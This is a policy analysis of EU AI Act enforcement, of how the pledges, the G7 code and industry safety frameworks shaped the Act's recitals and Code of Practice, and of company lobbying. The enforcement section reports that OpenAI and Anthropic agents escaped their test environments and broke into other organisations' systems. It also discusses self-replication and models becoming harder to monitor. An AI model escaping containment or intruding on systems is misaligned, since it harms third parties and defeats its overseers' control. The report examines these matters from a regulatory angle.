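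*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have around 80 staff, fewer than the 100 recommended by the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter.

The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and it can interview a company's employees during an investigation. Through either, an employee can reveal that the company skipped a test or changed a result, which specialists might never discover from the paperwork.

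Testing models is a bigger weakness. Shortly before August, Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, aiming to have the expanded capacity in operation by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Weak testing limits the Commission's enforcement powers as well as the quality of its information. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so it can't use that power without a convincing evaluation.

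### The first requests

The Commission used its powers for the first time in the last week of August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had written to only some developers of the most advanced models, because it was already in close contact with several. She didn't name the recipients.

Her main concern was how the companies prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. These questions closely follow the Code, which also covers the possibility that a model might steal itself.

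Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the mandatory summary of training content or had not answered informal questions. A spokesman quoted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) said the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

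For a year, a company could ignore an informal letter asking about copyright and its training data without penalty. Under the new powers, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a formal request, even if it never proves that the company broke the copyright rules.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from the two companies whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). That day, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests to leading developers covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

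A second round of questions followed in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises them from a report by the news outlet *Rapporteur*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response;
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest.

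The first two questions are surprisingly basic, given that by November the companies had disclosed the incidents four months earlier. Either the earlier answers hadn't settled them, or the Commission suspected there were incidents it hadn't heard about. The last question goes beyond the summer's events. If a developer can no longer follow what its model is doing, the monitoring it describes in its Model Report may not work.

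Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would be hard to argue, because the Act excludes research and testing before release. The Commission would have an easier case if it could show that a company had badly assessed the risks of a model already on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, was already on the market.

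To impose a fine, the Commission would also have to show intent or negligence. An escape doesn't prove either, since a careful company can miss an unknown software flaw. Ignoring an alarm or leaving a test system connected to the internet would be much better evidence, and the Commission has been asking about precautions against such failures.

### Whether the Commission will go further

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that critics inside the EU already think enforcement is too slow and short of resources. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to EU leaders. The signatories asked the Commission to follow its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

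The letter's signatories also object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example how much computation a company used for training or how a model scored in an evaluation. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with the White House pledges, where they could score only what companies chose to publish. The Commission is better placed, because it can demand unpublished evidence and punish false answers. But it will often have to trust a company's test results until it can repeat the tests itself.

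The Commission also has diplomatic reasons for caution. McNeil notes that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. The EU also needs Washington's support for the international agreement on AI safety it is seeking. But the incidents affected other companies' systems, and if the Commission let them pass without a formal decision, it would find it harder to deter the next provider. Binding commitments could be an attractive compromise because the Commission could require tighter test environments without having to defend its disputed authority in court.

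## How wording from the pledges reached the Act

Several phrases about dangerous capabilities in recital 110 of the Act come from the first White House pledge, almost certainly by way of the G7 code of October 2023. The Act's duties have more European origins. Parliament proposed rules on testing, cybersecurity and documentation for large models five weeks before the seven companies made their pledges.

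### Four tests of influence

Two texts about the same technology, written within a year of each other, will share some ideas even if nobody copied anything. Four questions help to separate borrowing from coincidence:

1. Which text came first? An earlier text can't have borrowed from a later one, though coming first doesn't prove influence.
2. Does the later text repeat unusual words, or even mistakes?
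3. What have the people involved said about it? They may exaggerate their influence or hide it.
4. What would the EU probably have done anyway? Its own earlier drafts are the best evidence.

The second and fourth questions can have different answers. For example, an official might have borrowed an American sentence to explain a cybersecurity requirement that the EU had already decided to impose.

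Wording in the pledges did not necessarily come from the companies. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* describes the pledges as "devised by the White House", though the companies had opportunities to shape them. The White House's fact sheet of 21 July, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), records that President Biden and Vice President Harris brought in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. The White House then hosted a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. But the fact sheet doesn't attribute any particular wording to either side.

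The White House clearly wanted to take the pledges abroad. The introduction to the pledges included a promise that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". According to the fact sheet, the administration had already consulted 20 governments about the pledges, including those of France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and wanted the pledges to "support and complement" the G7's work on AI under Japan's presidency. The list does not include the EU's own institutions.

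### From the pledges to the G7 code

The G7 had launched that work, the Hiroshima AI Process, in May 2023, two months before the pledges. On 7 September, seven weeks after the White House announcement, the ministers responsible for technology published a statement with ten possible principles for developers. Eight of the ten principles in the statement by the G7 (2023) take up the subject of a pledge, and several use nearly the same words:

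| Pledge, July 2023 | G7 draft principle, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" | "Work toward responsible information sharing among organizations developing AI and governments" |
| "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | "Invest in robust security controls, including cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" |
| "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" |

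The two principles without a pledge of their own concern risk management plans and technical standards.

The finished Hiroshima Process code of 30 October borrowed more from the pledges. Pledge 3 calls for an insider-threat programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", and the code repeats that phrase word for word. The match is not a coincidence, since the American text came first, the code repeats it at length, and the White House had announced that it wanted such a code.

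The Europeans also influenced the wording of the G7 code. In two places, the September principles add "placing on the market", a term from EU product law, to "deployment", whereas the pledges refer only to public releases. The final code also asks developers to address "systemic risks". That expression isn't in the pledges, but it was already in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Neither expression proves who drafted the code, but both suggest that it was not solely American work.

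The EU took part in the G7 process. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes it as a "non-enumerated" member of the G7. The presidents of the European Council and the Commission both attend the leaders' summits, and France, Germany and Italy are members in their own right. The paper also argues that the G7 principles closely mirror approaches the members were already exploring at home. That is true of the subjects the principles cover, but it can't explain the identical phrases.

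### The risk list in recital 110

Recital 110 explains what the Act means by systemic risk. Its second half lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", so the drafters acknowledged taking the list from elsewhere, without naming the source. The table compares phrases from pledge 1, the first action in the G7 code and the recital as given in the European Commission's *Recital 110*.

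| Subject | Pledge 1 | G7 code | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers to entry | "lower barriers to entry" | "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" | "barriers to entry can be lowered" |
| Weapons | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" |
| Hacking | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" |
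| Physical systems | "the capacity to control physical systems" | "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" |
| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
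| Disinformation | — | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" |
| Chain reactions | — | "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" | "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" |
| Defensive uses of hacking skills | "useful defensive applications" | "useful defensive applications" | — |
| Loss of control | — | — | "alignment with human intent" |

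The second row contains the best evidence of how the wording reached the Act. Pledge 1 has a comma between "design" and "acquisition", making them separate steps towards a weapon. The G7 code and the recital both lack that comma. The omission may have been meant to refer to the acquisition of designs, but the list would then no longer cover acquiring the weapon itself, so a slip is more likely. Manuscript scholars treat shared slips as evidence of copying because two copyists rarely make the same odd mistake independently. If the recital's wording had been copied directly from the American text, it would probably have the comma.

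One comma is weak evidence by itself, but other details support the same conclusion. The recital includes most of what the G7 code added to the pledge's list, including critical infrastructure, nuclear risks and models that train other models, but not the mention of non-state actors. Both the recital and the G7 code also refer to harm to "an entire domain activity", an unidiomatic phrase that two drafters are unlikely to have written independently.

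An earlier draft of the Act is even closer to the G7 code. In *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), a copy of the text from the law firm Schoenherr, the recital mentions the need to "devote attention" to these risks. The G7 code also uses "devote", while pledge 1 has "give significant attention" and the final version of the recital has "pay attention".

The recital even contains an editing error that remained when the Act became law. The G7 code refers to "the ways in which systems can enable" the discovery of vulnerabilities. The recital reorders the sentence and omits "which", leaving "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled".

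The pledge and the G7 code both state that a model's hacking capabilities can also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The recital omits this and lists only the danger. The omission probably makes little legal difference, because a provider may still release a model with such capabilities if it has dealt with the risk. But the provider can't cite the recital as support for keeping them.

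The additions matter more because disinformation and threats to democratic values bring the list closer to the European idea of systemic risk, which covers much more than weapons and hacking. The chain-reaction clause adds accidents that spread through a city or an industry. However, both additions were already in the G7 code, and it isn't clear which government proposed them there.

### A phrase from Bletchley

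The wording in the last row of the table comes instead from the first international summit on AI safety, which governments held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with ...". Recital 110 repeats this phrase exactly. The phrase appears in neither the pledges nor the G7 code.

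The declaration is therefore almost certainly the source. The EU took part in the summit, as did France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands, so the text would have been familiar in Brussels. It is hard to call the phrase American, because the British government hosted the summit, and China and more than 20 others took part alongside the United States.

A second phrase from the Bletchley declaration may have reached the Act, in its definition of high-impact capabilities. The declaration describes frontier models as ones whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition was in the Council's negotiating text by 28 November, less than four weeks after the summit. The timing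 is consistent with borrowing, but the shared wording is short and the idea is obvious, so this case is much weaker than the first.

### The recitals on security and testing

Recital 115, on cybersecurity, also follows the G7's Hiroshima Process code. Both suggest protecting weights, algorithms, servers and datasets "such as through operational security measures for information security", and both call for solutions suited to "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". Where the code has "adequate technical and institutional solutions", the recital has "adequate technical and established solutions", which makes less sense and looks like another rewriting mistake.

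Most of this wording did not come from the pledges. Pledge 3 is about model weights and does not mention algorithms, servers or datasets. The clearest link to the American text was the phrase "unsanctioned release", which appears in the pledge and the G7 code. Schoenherr's copy of the January 2024 draft still had "unsanctioned releases", but the final recital has "unauthorised releases", so the connection is not visible from the pledge and the published law alone.

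The recital omits the insider-threat programme, which the G7 had copied closely from the pledges. An EU provider has to consider theft and unauthorised access, but the Act does not require it to monitor its own employees. The later Code of Practice does cover insider threats.

Recital 114 of the EU AI Act, on testing, shares shorter phrases with the G7 code. Its "independent external testing" matches the code's "independent external testing measures", while pledge 1 refers to "external red-teaming" and "independent domain experts". The recital's "accountability and governance processes" also appear in the code, under an action on risk management that has no equivalent among the pledges. These phrases are common in regulation and would be weak evidence of borrowing if the neighbouring recitals didn't follow the code so closely.

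The borrowing probably happened late in the negotiations. The negotiating text of 28 November had no list of dangers like the one in recital 110, but the January draft did. That draft labels the recital "Text Origin: GSC", which presumably stands for the General Secretariat of the Council, the staff who support the member states' negotiators. The label identifies the office that supplied the text but not the person who borrowed from the G7 code.

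### What the EU had already proposed

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not regulate general-purpose models as such. As Brookings explains, the proposal treated AI mainly as a product with an intended purpose, such as scanning job applications. This approach was poorly suited to models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

In its December 2022 position on the Act, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, added rules for general-purpose systems that companies could use for high-risk purposes. Those systems would have had to meet requirements adapted from the high-risk rules, which cover risk management, technical documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission would have worked out the details in later legislation. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier, and the White House pledges came more than seven months later.

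Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 went further. Its Article 28b applied to foundation models, now called general-purpose models in the Act, even if no one used them for a high-risk purpose. It would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks through testing and analysis, for example by involving independent experts. Providers would also have had to ensure suitable cybersecurity throughout a model's life and draw up extensive technical documentation.

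By the first and fourth tests, the pledges can't be the origin of the EU's duties on testing, cybersecurity and documentation. At most, they affected the form those duties took. Parliament already wanted companies to test for danger, but its article named health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law as the things to protect, without singling out biological weapons, hacking or self-replication. The American list changed what Europeans wrote down as the typical dangers of an advanced model.

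The idea of a voluntary code was also partly European. On 31 May 2023, at a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, the Commission's Margrethe Vestager announced that the two sides would draft a voluntary code of conduct on AI within weeks. The G7 code eventually filled that role. Some of the ideas in the pledges may have first come up in those transatlantic talks, in which case each side borrowed from the other before anyone published a text.

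### The negotiations of October to December 2023

By autumn 2023 Parliament and the Council had to merge two quite different approaches. The Spanish government, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a tiered system, with basic requirements for all foundation models and stricter ones for "very capable" models and for general-purpose systems used on a large scale.

Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that France and Germany, among others, opposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models ahead of a meeting on 14 November. On 10 November, the news site Euractiv had reported that the entire law was at risk, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*.

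Italy, France and Germany, the three largest member states, then proposed an alternative in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, and that the law should not impose "un-tested norms" on foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, which could follow the G7 principles.

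The compulsory part was a model card for every foundation model. The governments listed examples of its contents, based on what they observed "today in the industry": the number of parameters, the intended uses and limitations, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later, after an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the problem.

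This paper is the best evidence of why the G7 code mattered in Brussels. Three governments that had helped write the code wanted it to replace binding rules. If they had succeeded, Europe would have governed these models mainly through commitments very similar to the White House pledges, along with a duty to publish a model card.

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers and added codes of practice. Nine days later the Spanish presidency sent the member states a version of its own, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It promised "only very limited obligations". Much of the final structure was there, including a separate article for models with systemic risk, but some important parts were different:

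| | Presidency text, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Also puts a model in the upper tier | One criterion for the Commission to consider |
| Model evaluation | Duty for all general-purpose models | Duty for models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | Only in the documentation, "where applicable" | Duty for models with systemic risk |
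| Marking AI-generated content | Duty for providers of models | Duty for providers of AI systems |

The first figure also appears in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which set 10^26 operations as the initial level above which developers had to report to the US government. The presidency's text used the same number four weeks later. A shared number is weaker evidence of copying than a shared sentence, since anyone choosing a round power of ten for the largest models of 2023 had only two or three candidates. Still, the EU's negotiators almost certainly knew the American figure, and copying it would have been the easy choice.

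They then abandoned it for a threshold ten times lower. Brookings noted in 2024 that no existing model was known to exceed the American threshold, whereas a few providers, including OpenAI and Google, could come under the EU's. At 10^26, neither the record-setter nor the follower from the earlier comparison would have met the presumption, although the test of business users might still have covered their providers. The 10,000 chips that reach the EU threshold in 23 days would take nearly eight months to reach the American one.

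Of the Act's duties, adversarial testing has the strongest case for having come from the American pledges. Parliament's Article 28b called for testing but did not use the term "adversarial testing". The presidency's upper tier included risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, almost exactly as they now stand in Article 55, but not adversarial testing. By then the pledges and the G7 code had both made red-teaming the standard method, and three governments had cited it as industry practice. Someone added adversarial testing to the upper tier before the final text. It may have been Parliament's negotiators, who had wanted thorough testing from the start, in which case the pledges and the G7 code would have contributed little more than the term.

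The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. The original proposal had classified AI by its uses, and the deal also classified models by what they could do. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes this change in its subtitle as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. The three governments did not get their voluntary system, but codes remained as a way to comply. Under the January draft, the AI Office was to take account of "international approaches" when it helped to draw up the codes. The same expression introduces the borrowed list in recital 110. This wording meant that the later Code of Practice could draw on the G7 code as well.

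None of this evidence is testimony. Küspert, who co-wrote the Brookings article, works at the AI Office, but the article presents the G7 code as a possible "stepping stone" towards international rules and does not describe how the recitals came about. The case for copying therefore rests on the texts themselves, which are enough to make it for recital 110.

### What developers asked for

Companies also lobbied the EU directly, and their requests often conflicted with their White House commitments. The most detailed example is Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, an October 2023 paper on the Spanish proposal.

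Google opposed thresholds based on computing power, training data or the number of users. It pointed out that better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computation, and that small models such as Mistral 7B had done surprisingly well. It also mentioned distillation, which remains a gap in the Commission's method of counting computation. Google preferred benchmarks of what a model can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

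Google also argued, less convincingly, that computation can't measure risk because a model with careful safety work and one without it could be trained with equal computation. But the threshold only determines who has to assess and reduce risks. If a company could avoid that duty by having good safeguards, someone would first have to assess the safeguards.

In the paper, Google called mandates for "universal red-teaming by external parties" disproportionate, arguing that the industry had no settled standards for such tests, that qualified testers were scarce, and that the same testers might see several competitors' secrets. Three months earlier, it had promised the White House external red-teaming. The two positions are partly compatible, because the pledge covered only the most powerful new models and let each company choose its testers. The pledge is harder to reconcile with Google's complaint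 that a requirement to test products before launch "seems disproportionate".

Google also wanted to disclose its red-teaming methods instead of the results. Pledge 6 had promised the results.

In the paper's passage on watermarks, Google used language from the pledges to argue to Brussels against a law. It wrote that it supported mechanisms to help users recognise AI-generated content, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both", a phrase that appears word for word in pledge 5. It then argued that the technology was too immature for legal requirements and that such efforts should "remain voluntary".

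The outcome was mixed for Google:

| Google's position | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| No threshold based on computation | A threshold of 10^25, which providers can contest |
| No threshold based on users | Number of users is one criterion for designation |
| No universal duty of external red-teaming | Internal testing is enough where appropriate |
| Disclose methods, not red-teaming results | Evaluation results go to authorities on request, not to the public |
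| Watermarking should stay voluntary | Compulsory marking for AI systems |
| A code of practice written with industry and experts | A code of practice, backed by legal duties |

The Act is weaker on external testing than the pledge Google had signed (third row), as Google had asked, but it might have come out the same without Google's paper. France, Germany and Italy were resisting any binding duties on models at the time, and Parliament's own text had mentioned independent experts only as one suitable method. Google's influence on the code of practice is also hard to establish, since the three governments wanted codes too. Google clearly did not get what it wanted on compute and watermarks.

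OpenAI had already argued in a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* magazine published in June 2023, that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. This was in line with the Commission's original focus on how AI is used. The final Act leaves general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, as OpenAI wanted, but places additional duties on their providers in a separate chapter.

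European developers had influence with their own governments. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, had Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, as an adviser and shareholder. In November 2023 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued that the EU should regulate products rather than the underlying models. The German start-up Aleph Alpha also opposed strict rules for foundation models. Italy, France and Germany made the same central argument in their joint paper and openly stated an industrial aim: rules under which "European players can emerge". That fits the reports of lobbying, but the Council already favoured regulating uses before Mistral existed, so the governments may have needed little persuading.

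Small European firms didn't all want the same thing. Many build products on other companies' models, and Brookings reports that they worried about depending on a few large suppliers. Rules for the model's developer would save them from answering for flaws they couldn't inspect. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes an earlier idea to make a code binding only on the major providers, most of them American. The final deal initially had a similar effect. Its upper tier was likely to apply mainly to OpenAI, Google and a few others, while a smaller developer that published its weights under an open licence also avoided most of the documentation duties.

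## How developers influenced the Code of Practice

The Code's central idea, risk tiers that trigger safeguards, came from policies AI companies had already written for themselves. Companies also lobbied against the drafts, and several provisions then changed in their favor. The borrowing is well documented, but the effect of the lobbying is harder to prove because no published record links a particular request to a particular change.

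### How the drafting worked

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They wrote the text, and everyone else commented on it in rounds:

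| Stage | Date | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Closed September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Comments until 30 March |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | — |

*Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the second draft was twice as long as the first. Participants had until 15 January to comment, less than four weeks over Christmas. A company with a large policy department could meet that deadline much more easily than a charity with one person working on the subject.

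Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that 15 American companies were on the invitation list, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations were limited to working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an app, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Sources told the campaigners that the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but never did.

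Civil society groups got one workshop, on 24 March 2025. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, expressed gratitude for it in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*. The third draft was already out when the workshop took place, and one participant recalled hearing that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) reports the same complaint from the technology lobby group CCIA, which said developers made up 5% of the participants, though they were the ones who would have to follow the Code. Both sides' figures can be right, but a headcount is a poor measure of influence when one group gets separate meetings with the drafters. Those meetings had some justification,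 because the drafters needed to know what was technically feasible and the Act did not require the AI Office to involve civil society at all.

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. The lead contractor, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, which could affect what the chairs noticed. No evidence has emerged that the consultants changed the text.

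### Safety frameworks as a model

In the White House pledges, companies committed to test their models but did not specify which results would stop a release. Some of the companies soon did so themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

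At the Seoul summit later that month, 16 companies jointly adopted the idea in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most of the leading American developers signed, as did Mistral and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Commitment 1 of the Code requires a very similar document, the Framework. The table compares the Seoul text's provisions with the European Commission text's requirements for the Framework and for the decision based on it.

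| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated | Set risk tiers and other criteria for acceptable risk, and justify them |
| Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Describe the safeguards needed once a model reaches each tier |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep it below the thresholds | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
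| Assign roles and responsibilities | Describe who is responsible for managing systemic risk |
| Explain how, if at all, outsiders are involved | Describe whether and how outsiders influence the decision to proceed |
| — | Estimate when models will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| — | Choose points during development for lighter tests |

These items are too similar in order and subject for coincidence, and in the third draft the drafters listed "industry best practice" and the experience of providers among their sources. The evidence for most of the borrowing in the Act is weaker because it rests on matching phrases.

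Under the Seoul commitments, a company chooses its own risks and thresholds, and no one is responsible for telling it if they are too lax. The Code requires signatories to cover four specified risks, keep their Safety and Security Framework at least at the state of the art, and send it to a regulator that can ask questions about it.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft with relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and model cards. For most measures, it includes passages from at least five companies. The paper presents these passages as evidence of precedent, not of legal compliance, and does not evaluate the merits of the Code or the companies' policies.

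Their caution is justified, because a sentence in a policy doesn't prove that the company follows it, and a passage can count as "relevant" while committing the company to much less than the Code does. For example, the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all mention external evaluation, so each would count as a precedent, but they commit the companies to less than the Code requires. CSET also found few precedents for deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable.

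The Code also influenced the companies. When Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, two drafts of the Code were already public and the companies' staff had been commenting on them. Some of what looks like industry precedent in those frameworks may be preparation for European rules.

The Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* (Küsters) that the Code could become a meaningless document that merely legitimises what companies already do. This is a fair worry about the tiers, since each company still defines its own. It applies much less to the deadlines for incident reports or the confidential Model Report, which no company had offered a regulator in that form.

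### What the companies asked for

Much of the lobbying is visible because Germany makes lobbyists file their papers in a public register. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2025) shows that Microsoft sent papers on the Code to the German economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. Google's entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2025), lists a 102-page document dated 15 January, the day comments on the second draft were due, and papers for the finance ministry and members of the Bundestag on 17 February.

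Although Germany had no vote on the chairs' wording, a German ministry was a useful ally for developers because Germany had a seat on the AI Board, which would later judge whether the Code was adequate.

Google and Microsoft both complained mainly that the drafts went beyond the Act. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* calls this "scope creep" and says the drafters were reviving ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. Microsoft's February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objects to rules so detailed that they would lock in today's methods. One of its examples is a commitment to spend a specific percentage of engineering hours on safety work.

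That example concerned the second draft's key performance indicators, which Google also criticized for creating perverse incentives. The third draft dropped all of them. The chairs said they had instead streamlined the text and sharpened the reporting commitments. They also credited feedback with "substantial changes", but did not say who had given it.

### External evaluation

Companies strongly opposed compulsory outside testing. The second draft called for them to give external evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing power, along with "non-restrictive" access to their models. Microsoft said in its February paper that this went far beyond existing norms. Google told the finance ministry that mandatory third-party assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks. In the shorter *AI Act Code of Practice*, written for members of the Bundestag,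 Google described these assessments as bureaucratic and as taking place at every step of development.

The third draft still made external assessment a duty, so Microsoft tried again in April. Its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the drafters to make outside testing optional, and to encourage it only when three conditions were met:

- the model poses additional risks compared with existing ones;
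- the provider lacks the expertise to assess the relevant risks itself;
- the provider can find qualified assessors.

The final Code requires outside evaluation, except for models similar to a safe earlier one and for signatories that cannot find qualified evaluators. These look much like Microsoft's first and last conditions, rewritten as exceptions. Microsoft may have influenced them, but the third draft already referred to "safe originator models" in its rules on risk analysis, so the drafters had considered lighter requirements for models derived from safe ones before the April paper. The scarcity of evaluators was also a common complaint, which the drafters would have had to address anyway.

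Microsoft's remaining condition would have mattered most, because a large developer can nearly always claim to have enough expertise of its own. Under the Code, in-house expertise is not a valid excuse when it comes to testing a model's dangerous capabilities. The developers gained some flexibility on this issue but did not get the main thing they argued for.

### The required level of security

The final Code describes an attacker where earlier drafts had named security levels, but its minimum still corresponds to RAND's SL3.

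Companies gained more flexibility in how they reach that minimum. In February Microsoft had called the rules on protecting stored weights overly prescriptive. It wanted them to specify outcomes, take account of how risky each protected asset was, and defer to technical standards where possible. The final Code partly meets these requests by allowing substitutes for listed measures, phasing in the requirements and exempting weaker models.

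Microsoft's April paper contains no complaint about protecting weights. The third draft may have already given the company enough, or the company may have decided to focus on external assessment. Neither possibility proves cause and effect. The drafters also had their own reason for leaving out the levels, because a European code that relied on a scale from RAND, an American think tank, could change in meaning whenever RAND revised the scale.

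### Fundamental rights

The best evidence of successful lobbying concerns discrimination. The second draft divided risks into "systemic risks", which companies had to assess, and "additional risks for consideration", which were optional. Large-scale illegal discrimination was one of the systemic risks. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for it to become optional, and the third draft moved it to the optional group.

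The timing is consistent with developers' influence, and the request was specific. The shared wording also suggests the companies coordinated, although both could have copied it from a trade association. But there is no sign of why the chairs agreed. They could have done so for a legal reason, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination is not obviously so. The third draft used the same test to decide when an optional risk needed attention.

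Critics thought it was the wrong test. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that under the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A model used in thousands of products can spread a familiar kind of harm much more widely. CDT also called the draft an outlier, since the international approaches cited in the Act include bias and discrimination. In the White House pledges, for example, Google and Microsoft promised in 2023 to give significant attention to bias and discrimination in their red-teaming. In 2025 they asked Europe to make the subject optional.

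The people who had negotiated the Act were angrier still. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), current and former members of the European Parliament protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", and said the negotiators had never intended this. The first signatory, Brando Benifei, who had led the talks for Parliament, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have something to do with the change, though he did not claim to know what the chairs were thinking.

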